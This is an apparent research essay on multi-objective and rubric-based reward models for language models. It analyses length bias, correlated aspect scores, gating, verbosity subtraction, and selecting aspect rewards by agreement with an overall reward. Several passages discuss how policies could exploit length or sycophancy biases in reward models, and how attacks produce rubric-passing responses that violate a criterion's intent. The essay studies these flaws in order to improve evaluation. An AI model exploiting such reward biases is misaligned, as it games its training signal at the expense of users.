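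Two outputs can therefore correlate highly even if their weights are quite different. Suppose the features have a variance of 9 in the first direction and 1 in every other. The weights $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ have a cosine similarity of only .50, but their outputs correlate at $9/10 = .90$. Training on overall preference could easily produce such a dominant direction, because the original model had to output only one number. If that number partly followed length, all 19 outputs could easily follow length too.

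Some evidence suggests that the backbone's directions overlap. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared ArmoRM's internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and found cosine similarities from .34 to .95. In a Skywork reward model with a single output, they ranged from .53 to .92. These directions apparently come from the models' activations rather than the weights of ArmoRM's 19 outputs, so they show overlap only in the activations from which the outputs are computed. Nadaf also found that length had almost no effect on ArmoRM's score, but tested only three pairs of responses.

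ArmoRM has a partial multitrait-multimethod design. Wang and colleagues kept similar objectives from different datasets separate because different raters had scored them by different rubrics. The model therefore has two outputs for helpfulness, plus HelpSteer's "correctness" and UltraFeedback's "truthfulness", which are nearly the same quality. Correlations among these four outputs would show how much the source of the labels matters, but the paper doesn't report them. Even then, agreement between the two sources would be partly due to the backbone that the outputs share.

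### What the gate learns

ArmoRM combines its outputs into a single reward using a gate, a small network that reads the prompt and assigns each output a weight. The weights $g_k(x)$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the reward is $R = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$. The gate is meant to make safety count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a maths problem.

Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten datasets of overall preferences, again with the Bradley–Terry loss. Let $\Delta_k$ be output $k$'s score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and let $\bar\Delta = \sum_k g_k \Delta_k$ be the same difference in the combined reward. One training step on this pair changes the gate's raw value for output $k$, before the conversion to weights, in proportion to

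$$g_k\,(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)$$

The gate gives an output more weight when that output favours the chosen response by more than the current mixture does, whatever the output is called. If people tended to choose longer answers and the truthfulness output followed length, the gate would give truthfulness more weight, and a developer reading the weights would conclude that people cared about truth. A truthfulness output that did detect false claims could lose weight on prompts where annotators missed them.

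The full system scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for the far larger Nemotron-4 340B. As with Nemotron, this score is evidence that the combined reward works, but not that each output measures the attribute it is named after.

### Length in the labels

Some of the correlation with verbosity was already in the ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the correlation between helpfulness and each other attribute in both versions of HelpSteer. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted how often two ratings favoured different responses to the same prompt, excluding ties. They also had ArmoRM score new responses from small fine-tuned models and correlated its outputs. In the table, the pairs for the first four qualities come from HelpSteer, and those for the last three come from UltraFeedback.

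| Compared with helpfulness | HelpSteer ratings | HelpSteer2 ratings | Pairs ordered differently | ArmoRM outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .85 | .94 | 3% | .98 |
| Coherence | .63 | .50 | 7% | .91 |
| Complexity | .24 | .18 | 20% | .10 |
| Verbosity | .26 | .06 | 23% | −.16 |
| Honesty | | | 18% | .85 |
| Instruction-following | | | 16% | .88 |
| Truthfulness | | | 19% | .81 |

Noisy ratings may hide a stronger link between verbosity and helpfulness in HelpSteer, which supplied ArmoRM's verbosity labels. The two correlate at .26, which seems too weak to explain a strong verbosity bias, but only one annotator rated each response. In the first round of HelpSteer2, before its developers improved the process, agreement between annotators was .47 for helpfulness and .34 for verbosity. If HelpSteer's ratings were about as reliable, correcting for noise would raise the correlation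 to $.26/\sqrt{.47 \times .34} = .65$. Outputs that learned the predictable part of these labels could therefore correlate at well over .26. The .65 may be too high, because the same person rated both attributes and some of the .26 may be a halo effect that no model could learn from the text.

Pooling responses across prompts also hides part of the relationship between verbosity and helpfulness. According to *Poolwise* (2026), 46% of the variation in HelpSteer's verbosity ratings lies between prompts, compared with almost none in HelpSteer2. Within a prompt, the link between the two ratings is fairly strong. When two responses to the same prompt differed on both ratings, the more verbose one was rated more helpful 77% of the time.

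The annotation guidelines help explain why. Correctness ratings also cover completeness, and HelpSteer2's guidelines, which derive mainly from HelpSteer's, give the top verbosity rating to a long response whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". Useful detail can therefore raise both ratings, and so can padding that annotators mistake for detail. In one example from the guidelines, a list of eczema remedies that recommends eight over-the-counter products in a row and then breaks off mid-word gets 4 out of 4 for verbosity and 3 for both helpfulness and correctness. However, in another example, the answer "No" to a yes-or-no question gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence gets 3.

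If length affects helpfulness ratings, it almost certainly affects correctness ratings too. In the final HelpSteer2 data, annotators agreed at about .79 on each attribute. If their errors were independent, averages of three ratings would have a reliability of about .92. Two such averages could not then be expected to correlate at more than .92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing, but they correlate at .94. The two ratings must therefore share some of the annotators' errors, as they would if someone who disliked a response marked it down on both. *Poolwise* gives a lower reliability for a single correctness rating, .63, which increases the amount by which the observed correlation exceeds the expected maximum.

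The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell to .06 in HelpSteer2, which interprets the drop as a sign that verbosity influenced annotators less. The drop may also reflect longer responses, which averaged about 1,500 characters, up from about 500. Extra length is less likely to supply something missing when most answers are already long.

The evidence for UltraFeedback is weaker. GPT-4's ratings of truthfulness and helpfulness order 19% of pairs differently, so they are less redundant than the human ratings of correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer. These figures don't show how closely either rating follows length. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) describes an earlier model by some of ArmoRM's developers that averaged UltraFeedback's four ratings into one helpfulness score.

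ArmoRM's UltraFeedback outputs change together with the form of a response. Tsoi and Dönmez trained policies that wrote up to about 970 words and repeated themselves heavily. When they blocked the repetition, which roughly halved the length, the scores for both helpfulness and the second quality rose by .10 to .15. Less repetition should make an answer more helpful, but it is harder to see why it should make one more truthful. Whether the scores rise or fall with length depends on the responses. Here both were lower for the longer text, and the −.16 in the table likewise shows that ArmoRM's helpfulness output does not always rise with verbosity.

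This evidence does not show how much of the bias came from the labels and how much from the backbone. A researcher could test this by refitting the 19 outputs to the same ratings on a backbone not trained on preference data and checking whether the correlations with verbosity fell. The test would take little compute, because Wang and colleagues fitted the outputs by ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

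### Subtracting verbosity

Because the gate's weights cannot be negative, the gate has no way to cancel a bias that most of the outputs share. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted the outputs before combining them:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that $r_i'$ had zero correlation with $r_{\text{verbose}}$ on a reference dataset. With Pearson correlation, the covariance must be zero, so

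$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}},\; r_{\text{verbose}}) = \operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}}) - \lambda_i \operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0$$

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}})}{\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})}$$

The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is the slope from a regression of the output on verbosity, and $r_i'$ is the residual. If the output and the verbosity score have equal spreads and correlate at .60, then $\lambda_i = .60$ and $r_i'$ keeps $1 - .60^2 = 64\%$ of the output's variance.

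In practice, the paper used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, with UltraFeedback as the reference data. Subtracting verbosity changes the ranks, so no formula gives $\lambda_i$ and it has to be found by search. A Spearman correlation of zero also doesn't guarantee a Pearson correlation of zero.

Substituting the adjusted outputs into the reward shows what the correction does overall:

$$R = \sum_i g_i r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i \lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

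It gives verbosity a negative weight, which the gate could not have learned by itself. Nemotron's developers got a similar result more directly, by searching for the weights on the model's five outputs that scored best on RewardBench. *HelpSteer2* reports a weight of −.33 for verbosity.

### What zero correlation proves

A score that has zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback can still have a length bias on other data, or among responses to the same prompt on UltraFeedback. In the case above, where the variances are 1 and the covariance is .60, suppose that half of each score's variance lies between prompts, and that .20 of the covariance lies between prompts and .40 within them. Subtracting $.60\, r_{\text{verbose}}$ removes .30 from each part of the covariance, which leaves −.10 between prompts and +.10 within them. The pooled correlation is then exactly zero, but the adjusted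 score still correlates with verbosity at .32 among responses to the same prompt. Comparisons between such responses are the ones that matter in training, so a policy could still exploit length.

The verbosity output is also an imperfect measure of length. If an aspect score correlates .60 with true length, the verbosity output correlates .80 with it, and the score and the output are related only through length, the adjusted score will still correlate with length at about .25. If part of the verbosity output is the same for every response to a prompt, subtracting that part doesn't change how the responses rank.

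A correlation of zero with length may be the wrong target. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six LLM judges score answers against rubrics. For a given question, longer answers tended to score higher (median rank correlations of .60 to .74). Yet answers from one family of writers were 2.3 times as long as those from another and got nearly the same average score (.868 and .875). The paper concludes that longer answers to a question scored higher because they covered more criteria. The judges were not trained reward models, but correcting for length poses the same problem. If a perfect completeness score correlated .60 with verbosity, removing the part that verbosity predicts would leave a score that correlated only .80 with completeness.

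The correction also does nothing about features that are unrelated to verbosity. If two outputs correlate at .80 with each other and at .60 with verbosity, their correlation after adjustment is

$$\frac{.80 - .60^2}{1 - .60^2} = .69$$

The remaining .69 could be a real relationship between the qualities, or a shared liking for confident wording.

### Biases that remain in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, four of them near the state of the art. All five models give a single overall reward, so the results show which biases remain under current training but not whether aspect scores have the same biases.

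Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school maths questions with three answers each: a wrong one of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct one at about 477 words. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, preferred the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models did the reverse, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

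One of their results is evidence against using zero correlation between reward and length as a test for length bias. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the overcorrected models, had a rank correlation of +.27 between reward and length on a broad benchmark. A developer who saw only that figure would subtract length from the score, which would increase the model's existing penalty on wordy correct answers. The correlation may be positive because better answers in the benchmark were longer. Distinguishing this from length bias requires a comparison that holds correctness fixed, as RM-Bench also does.

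Instead of adjusting scores, Fein and colleagues adjusted the model's internal representation. They averaged the representations of wordy correct answers and of concise ones, took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1, and removed it from every response's representation $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

This raised Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation with length slightly, to .31, and cut the DeBERTa model's from .61 to .07. In a separate test with 64 responses to each of 512 prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from .10 to .04 across the five models, a larger drop than a correction fitted to pooled data produced. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

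Other biases were larger or harder to remove. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and removing a direction for uncertainty reduced this effect. The models also favoured the user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases on questions that they had answered correctly without a hint. This bias was harder to correct, because removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. All five models weakly preferred text in the style of particular language models. A multi-objective model built on one of these backbones could inherit any of these biases in every output, and subtracting verbosity would not remove them.

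### Separating and reweighting the outputs

Another approach is to make the outputs uncorrelated from the start. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the rejected response's representation from the chosen one's for 550,000 pairs of responses. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most, and made each direction one output of their "decomposed reward model".

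The method guarantees that $\mathbf{w}_j^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_k = 0$ for any two outputs, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of the differences. This makes their scores uncorrelated on the training pairs, so they would look perfectly distinct there whatever they measured. Real qualities are usually correlated, so uncorrelated outputs cannot represent each of them separately.

The outputs are unlabelled, and Luo and colleagues warn that the method does not control what each one means. For each of several test categories, they picked the best of the top 100 outputs. With a small Gemma model, output 9 was best, or tied for best, at predicting both user-friendliness (80%) and humour (96%), and output 12 was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Picking the best of 100 on the test data inflates these figures, though 96% is too high to be luck alone. The first output had the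 highest overall accuracy, slightly higher than a conventional single-output model's (73.5% against 73.3% on RewardBench), so it probably captures something close to overall preference, including any length bias in that preference.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, kept named outputs and changed their weights. Their reward model has ten outputs for safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, trained on ratings from Llama3-70B-Instruct. They noticed that rules whose ratings were more spread out predicted human preference less well. The measure of spread was entropy, $H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \log p_k(z)$, where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses to which rule $k$ gives rating $z$. Across the ten rules, entropy correlated with accuracy at −.84 in one dataset and −.96 in another. ENCORE therefore sets the weights to

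$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 2$ by default. A rule with an entropy of 1 then gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. The resulting reward beat equal weights and several other baselines on RewardBench's safety tasks.

Entropy is a questionable guide to a rule's quality. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, although it could not distinguish any two responses. Even a rule that ranked every pair correctly would have the maximum entropy if it spread its ratings evenly from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues offer a proof that high-entropy rules get little weight in training, but they assume that such a rule doesn't rate better responses higher, which is what they need to show.

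Computing the weights requires no preference labels, but the only justification for them is how well each rule predicts people's overall choices. If people favoured longer or more confident answers, a safety rule that did the same would look more accurate, and low entropy would then indicate this bias.

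## What happens when aspect rewards are selected by agreement with an overall reward?

Some developers rely on agreement with overall preference more directly than ENCORE does. They list several candidate aspect scores, keep the one that agrees best with an overall reward, and discard the rest. *ALaRM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this rule. Its models are now far out of date, but the study trained a policy on each candidate, including the rejected ones, so its results give some idea of what the rule gained and lost.

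### A copilot for the overall reward

Lai and colleagues observed that people compare long texts inconsistently, which makes an overall reward learned from their choices noisy. They expected aspect scores to help, but different aspects can conflict, and a weighted sum makes it hard to tell which aspect caused a change. They therefore looked for a "copilot", an aspect score that rarely contradicts the overall reward. They argued that removing the conflicting signals would give the policy a steadier direction.

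The overall reward was UltraRM-13B, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. For each training prompt, the starting policy generated one output by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and one by sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. UltraRM and each candidate score then ranked the two outputs. A candidate's inconsistency is the percentage of pairs it ranks in the opposite order to UltraRM, excluding pairs that UltraRM scored equally. The rule keeps the candidate with the lowest inconsistency.

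During training, an output with a low overall reward gets only that reward. Once the overall reward passes a threshold $t$, the total becomes

$$R = w\,z + \sum_i \sigma(a_i), \qquad z \ge t$$

where $z$ is UltraRM's score, standardised over a set of sampled outputs, and the $a_i$ are the aspect score's values for the parts of the output. The threshold was 0.6 for question answering and 0.5 for translation, each of which let through about the top 30% of sampled outputs. The weight $w$ was 5 for question answering and 3 for translation. The function $\sigma$ turns every aspect value into a positive number, so an output above the threshold always earns more than one below it.

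This transformation has the side effect of rewarding length, because $\sigma$ makes every score positive. The grammar score is −1 for a token with an error and 0 for any other token, and $\sigma$ turns these into .27 and .50. Correcting an error therefore adds .23 to the reward, while writing one more correct token adds .50. The factuality score is −0.5 for a false sentence and +0.5 for a correct one. If $\sigma$ applies to each sentence, as it does to each token in translation, these become .38 and .62, so adding a false sentence raises the reward by .38, while correcting one raises it by only .24. The selection step, however, compared rates, such as the share of correct sentences in an answer, so it tested a different measure of factuality from the length-rewarding one used to train the policy.

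### What the rule chose

For question answering, Lai and colleagues used a T5-large policy. The candidate rewards were the factuality, relevance and completeness models of Wu and colleagues, plus the number of tokens. For translation, they used a small multilingual T5 and Spanish–English text from the European Parliament. The candidate rewards came from a grammar checker, a readability formula, and a language detector's confidence that the text is in the right language. The later ablation also tested length.

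The rule chose factuality for question answering and grammar for translation. The paper plots the inconsistencies without giving the numbers in its text, but it describes factuality's inconsistency as significantly lower than that of the other three candidates.

Ties may explain part of this. Lai and colleagues mention leaving out ties in UltraRM's scores, but not ties in the candidate's. If the candidate's ties stay in, they count as agreement, so a score that gave every output the same value would have an inconsistency of zero. Suppose that a coarse score ties on half the pairs and contradicts UltraRM on 40% of the others, while a finer score never ties and contradicts UltraRM on 30%. The coarse score has an inconsistency of 20% and is selected, although it contradicts UltraRM more often on the pairs it ranks.

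Both chosen scores probably tie often. The trained policies' translations averaged about 37 tokens, and about 1.2% of tokens had errors, or roughly 0.44 errors per translation. More than half of the translations must therefore have been error-free, and any two of those tie. Answers to questions were only a few sentences long, so their factuality rates would often be equal too. Random error in a score works in the opposite direction, because it makes a candidate contradict UltraRM more often. The rule therefore also favours reliable scores over noisy ones, whatever they measure.

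The choice of pairs also affects how often the two scores agree. Sampling from a weak model often produces a much worse text than greedy decoding, and many sensible scores will agree on which is better. But the policy generates all its training outputs by sampling, and the aspect score counts only for the top 30% of them, where the two scores may agree much less.

### Training on the rejected candidates

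In the ablation, Lai and colleagues trained a separate policy with each candidate in the copilot's place and compared the policies' outputs in pairs. UltraRM and an outside judge, gpt-3.5-turbo, each judged every comparison. The table gives each policy's average win rate against the other three for the same task, excluding ties, and the variation over three training runs.

| Task | Aspect score | Win rate by UltraRM | Win rate by gpt-3.5-turbo |
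|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Factuality (chosen) | 51.9 ± 1.7 | 54.7 ± 0.7 |
| Questions | Relevance | 46.9 ± 0.7 | 55.4 ± 1.1 |
| Questions | Completeness | 49.5 ± 0.8 | 45.0 ± 1.5 |
| Questions | Length | 51.7 ± 0.2 | 44.8 ± 1.3 |
| Translation | Grammar (chosen) | 51.6 ± 0.6 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| Translation | Confidence | 49.2 ± 0.5 | 48.7 ± 1.3 |
| Translation | Readability | 49.5 ± 0.4 | 50.6 ± 1.1 |
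| Translation | Length | 49.7 ± 0.3 | 50.1 ± 1.8 |

The head-to-head results are easier to test than these averages. If the ± is a standard deviation, a 95% confidence interval from three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so a win rate of 51 ± 1 is compatible with no difference.

By this standard, the outside judge's slight preference for relevance over factuality (51.1 ± 1.0 head to head) could easily be chance, as could UltraRM's preference for factuality over length (50.5 ± 1.6). In translation, none of the judge's comparisons shows a clear difference, so the ablation provides no outside evidence that grammar was the right choice.

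In question answering, the judge preferred the factuality policy to the length policy in 58.7 ± 0.8% of comparisons, so if the judge is reliable, the rule was right to reject length. UltraRM preferred the length policy to the relevance policy in 53.6 ± 0.3% of comparisons, but the judge preferred the relevance policy in 57.0 ± 1.8%.

The rule therefore did not select length, even though UltraRM scored the length policy about as highly as the factuality policy. Avoiding length was a good result, but it also means that a candidate's agreement with UltraRM on the original pairs did not predict UltraRM's score for the resulting policy. The rule also did not select relevance, which the judge rated as highly as factuality. This did no measurable harm here because only one copilot could be used, but a developer who wanted several aspect scores could have lost a useful one.

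A length bias in UltraRM might explain why it rated the relevance policy low and the length policy high. Wu and colleagues found that answers were shorter when relevance had more weight. Comparing the two policies' outputs at equal length would test this.

Lai and colleagues noticed that the two evaluators conflicted. They attributed the conflict to biases and flaws in the overall reward, such as constantly overlooking or overvaluing some aspects, and wrote that this concern "falls outside this paper's scope". But it is probably the main concern for anyone deciding whether to use the rule, because the rule treats every disagreement with the overall reward as a fault in the aspect score.

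### Who can judge the result?

UltraRM selected the aspect score, supplied most of the training reward and then evaluated the policies. A candidate aspect score that pushes the policy towards outputs that UltraRM scores highly will tend to do well in that evaluation even if UltraRM's scores are wrong. The study's factuality results have a similar problem, since the model that measured factuality had also supplied the training signal.

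The outside judge avoids this circularity, and its judgments change the interpretation of the main result. The table compares the policy trained with both rewards to policies trained in simpler ways on the same questions.

| Combined policy against | Win rate by UltraRM | Win rate by gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reward alone | 50.9 ± 0.5 | 59.1 ± 1.9 |
| Factuality alone | 57.3 ± 3.9 | 49.2 ± 4.0 |
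| Plain sum of the two | 51.5 ± 1.1 | 54.0 ± 5.9 |

According to the judge, adding factuality to the overall reward clearly helped. But the judge rated training on factuality alone about as highly as training on both, so its verdicts give no evidence that the overall reward contributed anything. In translation, the judge's average win rates for the four training methods ranged only from 48.6% to 51.7%. The combined policy and the policy trained on UltraRM alone also had the same mean grammar error rate, 1.203%.

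A single judge is still a weak check. Lai and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the comparisons where it chose the same output twice. This controls for a preference for whichever output comes first, but not for other preferences, such as one for a confident tone. If the judge and UltraRM disagree, we can't tell which is wrong. Even if they agree, they may share a bias, because UltraRM comes from the UltraFeedback project, which used ratings from GPT-4, and the judge is another OpenAI model. The study had no human evaluators.

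### Rubrics that must predict preferences

Later methods mostly use agreement to filter rubric criteria for LLM judges, so their results concern judges and not trained aspect models. *OpenRubrics* (2025) asks a language model to predict people's preferences using a whole rubric, and keeps a prompt's rubric only if the predictions match the human labels. *CDRRM* (2026) filters whole rubrics in a similar way, then trains a rubric generator on those that remain. Both filters check only the final verdict, so a rubric with one good criterion can pass even if several others are irrelevant.

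*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) filters criteria individually. A language model compares the preferred and rejected responses in 1,000 pairs and lists criteria on which they differ. The method merges similar criteria, then keeps a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs to which it applies. The paper's example of a criterion to drop is length, which separates many pairs but favours the preferred response only about half the time. That result depends on the data, since the same filter would have kept length if annotators had favoured long answers.

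They measured the rubric's quality in several ways, before and after this selection. Both versions had 20 criteria.

| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting preferences | 65.0% | 68.6% |
| Effective dimensions | 15 | 11 |
| Criteria that apply to a typical prompt | 58% | 34% |
| Agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | .53 | .50 |
| Successful attacks | 46.4% | 43.2% |

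The number of effective dimensions is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of variance in the criterion scores along the $i$-th principal component. Twenty uncorrelated criteria with equal variance would give 20, and perfectly correlated criteria would give 1. Selection by agreement made the rubric better at predicting preferences but left it measuring fewer distinct things. Some of the drop in dimensions may come from the selected criteria applying to fewer prompts, which could concentrate the variance in the few criteria that apply widely.

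An attack succeeds when a language model writes a response that scores at least 7 out of 10 on a criterion but, according to another language model, violates the criterion's intent. Selection by agreement barely reduced the success rate. When Roy and colleagues instead rewrote the unselected criteria to close the loopholes that attacks had exposed, the rate fell to 36.0%. Accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at 64.9%, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the improvement. The attack rates are rough because a majority of human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the judging model reported.

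The gain in accuracy also depended on the judge. With Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges, the selected rubric gave lower accuracy than no rubric. Roy and colleagues exclude from their method any criterion that should override preferences, such as a minimum standard of safety. This limit is sensible because a safety criterion is most useful when people would have chosen the unsafe answer.

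### Substitutes for human preference

Measuring agreement with preferences requires preference labels. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) avoid needing them by assuming that GPT-4o's answers are generally better than those of the much smaller Llama3-8B, and they drop any criterion that favours the smaller model's answers. The assumption is reasonable on average but less so for individual qualities. If Llama3-8B wrote more concise answers to some prompt, a valid conciseness criterion would favour them and be dropped.

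The method also splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes redundant criteria and gives less weight to correlated ones. The full system raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 73.3% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, and from 67.1% to 73.7% on a large set of human preferences. The ablations in the main text vary the stopping rule and the source of sample answers but keep the filter, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the filter.

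The effect of the weights is easier to isolate. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the judge's error rate, which falls as

$$\frac{(\mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\mu})^2}{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}}$$

rises. Here $\mathbf{w}$ holds the criteria's weights, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ measures how well each criterion predicts the preferred response, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors. Estimating $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ would require preference labels, so they estimate only the correlations and set the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Suppose that three criteria have equal variance, two of them correlate at .80, and the third is unrelated to both. Each correlated criterion then gets $1/\sqrt{1.8} = .75$ times the weight of the third, so the rubric no longer counts their shared content twice.

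These weights beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points in all four combinations of judge and benchmark. The differences on JudgeBench are less certain because it had only 350 pairs, while the human preference set had over 10,000. Unlike selection by agreement, this weighting gives a criterion credit for being different from the others, and it still improved the prediction of preferences.

Shen and colleagues also trained policies on the resulting scores. They report that the reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubrics, but these percentages are hard to compare because each method's reward was measured with its own rubric. Better evidence comes from HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, where one policy improved by 12.5 points on completeness and 5.5 on accuracy. Again, this is evidence for the full system rather than for the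 filter alone.

The standard can also come from the rubric itself. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, drops a criterion if the two models with the highest scores fail it and the model with the lowest score passes. The other criteria largely determine those scores, so the filter removes criteria that conflict with the majority. It could remove a badly worded criterion, but it could also remove the only criterion that tests something strong models do badly. This filter and four others, such as one that removes criteria every model passes, eliminated 34.9% of the original 12,920 criteria.

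Agreement is a much better standard when the aspect reward is meant to measure preference, because a criterion meant to capture a user's taste should agree with that user's choices. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) derives criteria from one user's history and keeps those that hold consistently across it.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

A judge's preference between two answers can be valid and still support the wrong criterion. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks which of four numbers is prime, and a candidate criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two separate steps. Editing a good answer to violate the criterion removed its whole justification. The judge preferred the original because it had a justification, not because it had two steps, but this preference appeared to support the criterion. When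 the method split an answer's one-step justification into two steps, the judge found the two versions equally good, and the method rejected the criterion. A filter that counted only agreement with the initial preference would have kept it.

Developers can also keep scores that disagree. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) averages a rubric score, a general-quality score and programmed checks of explicit constraints, without testing whether they agree. On RewardBench 2, the general score alone reached 80.0%, the rubric score alone 77.0%, and the two together 84.7%. The gain must come from responses that the two scores ranked differently, because averaging scores that rank responses identically leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding the programmed checks raised the result to 85.1%.

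The benefit was smaller in training. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average over three benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 47.2 with the rubric score alone, to 47.8 with the general score added, and to 49.9 with the programmed checks. Weng and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the general score during training because they expected specific criteria to matter more as responses improved. The threshold in *ALaRM* has a similar rationale, but *ALaRM* keeps the overall reward at full weight throughout. Weng and colleagues did not compare schedules for reducing the weight, and their method does not handle severe disagreements between the scores differently.

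## When does selection by agreement copy the overall reward's biases?

Selection by agreement copies a bias when the overall reward and a candidate aspect score share it. The bias raises that candidate's agreement with the overall reward, so the rule may select that candidate over a better measure of the quality. Simple algebra shows how small the bias can be and still change the choice.

### An illustration with two factuality scores

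The numbers in this example are invented. Let $F$ be the true factuality of a response and $L$ its length, both with variance 1 and unrelated to each other. The overall reward is

$$H = .5F + .7L + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random error with a variance of .26, which gives $H$ a variance of 1. A developer has two candidate factuality scores:

$$X_1 = .8F + .6e, \qquad X_2 = .6F + .8L$$

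where $e$ is random error with variance 1, unrelated to everything else. $X_1$ is noisy but has no length bias. $X_2$ has no random error, but length affects it more than factuality does.

Every variable has variance 1, so the correlations follow from the weights. Two normally distributed scores with correlation $\rho$ rank a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ of pairs in the same order.

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
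|---|---|---|
| Correlation with factuality | .80 | .60 |
| Correlation with $H$ | $.5 \times .8 = .40$ | $.5 \times .6 + .7 \times .8 = .86$ |
| Pairs ranked in the same order as by $H$ | 63% | 83% |

The rule keeps $X_2$ by a wide margin, although $X_1$ is the better measure of factuality.

A much weaker length bias would have the same result. If length has a weight of $b$ in $H$ instead of .7, $X_2$ correlates with $H$ at $.30 + .8b$, while $X_1$ still correlates at .40. The rule therefore picks $X_2$ whenever $b$ is above .125, and at $b = .125$ length explains only 1.6% of the variance in the overall reward. With no length bias, the rule picks $X_1$, which agrees with $H$ on 63% of pairs, compared with 60% for $X_2$.

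Including raw length among the candidates is not a sufficient check. Raw length correlates with $H$ at $b$, so it beats $X_1$ only if $b$ is above .40. Even if token count loses to factuality, as it did for Lai and colleagues, the overall reward's length bias may still be strong enough to favour a score like $X_2$.

Suppose the developer now adds the chosen score to the overall reward. The two possible totals are

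$$H + X_2 = 1.1F + 1.5L + \varepsilon, \qquad H + X_1 = 1.3F + .7L + \varepsilon + .6e$$

Adding $X_2$ more than doubles the weight on length, but it also raises the weight on factuality, so length still counts about 1.4 times as much as factuality, as in $H$ alone. Adding $X_1$ reduces that ratio to about .5. The next table gives the average effect of sampling 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, in standard deviations above a typical response.

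| Reward | Gain in factuality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ alone | .88 | 1.24 |
| $H + X_2$ | 1.01 | 1.37 |
| $H + X_1$ | 1.37 | .74 |

Adding $X_2$ improves factuality slightly because it reduces the effect of the random error in $H$. A developer who measured only factuality would see this improvement and might never learn that the rejected score would have improved factuality much more, with shorter responses.

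### Random errors and shared errors

The overall reward in the example has a systematic part, $S = .5F + .7L$, and a random part, $\varepsilon$. If the random part is unrelated to the candidates, then for any candidate $X$

$$\operatorname{Corr}(X, H) = \operatorname{Corr}(X, S)\,\sqrt{r_{HH}}$$

where $r_{HH}$ is the reliability of the overall reward, here .74. The square root is the same for every candidate, so with enough pairs the rule ranks candidates by how closely they match $S$. $X_2$ correlates with $S$ at more than .999. It is almost exactly the overall reward without the random error, and the length bias is part of what it reproduces.

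The rule therefore works well when the overall reward's errors are mostly random, because more pairs can make up for the lost precision. With no length bias in $H$, a developer would need about 1,200 pairs for the gap between $X_1$ and $X_2$ to reach two standard errors. But if the errors are systematic and a candidate shares them, more pairs only make the wrong choice more certain.

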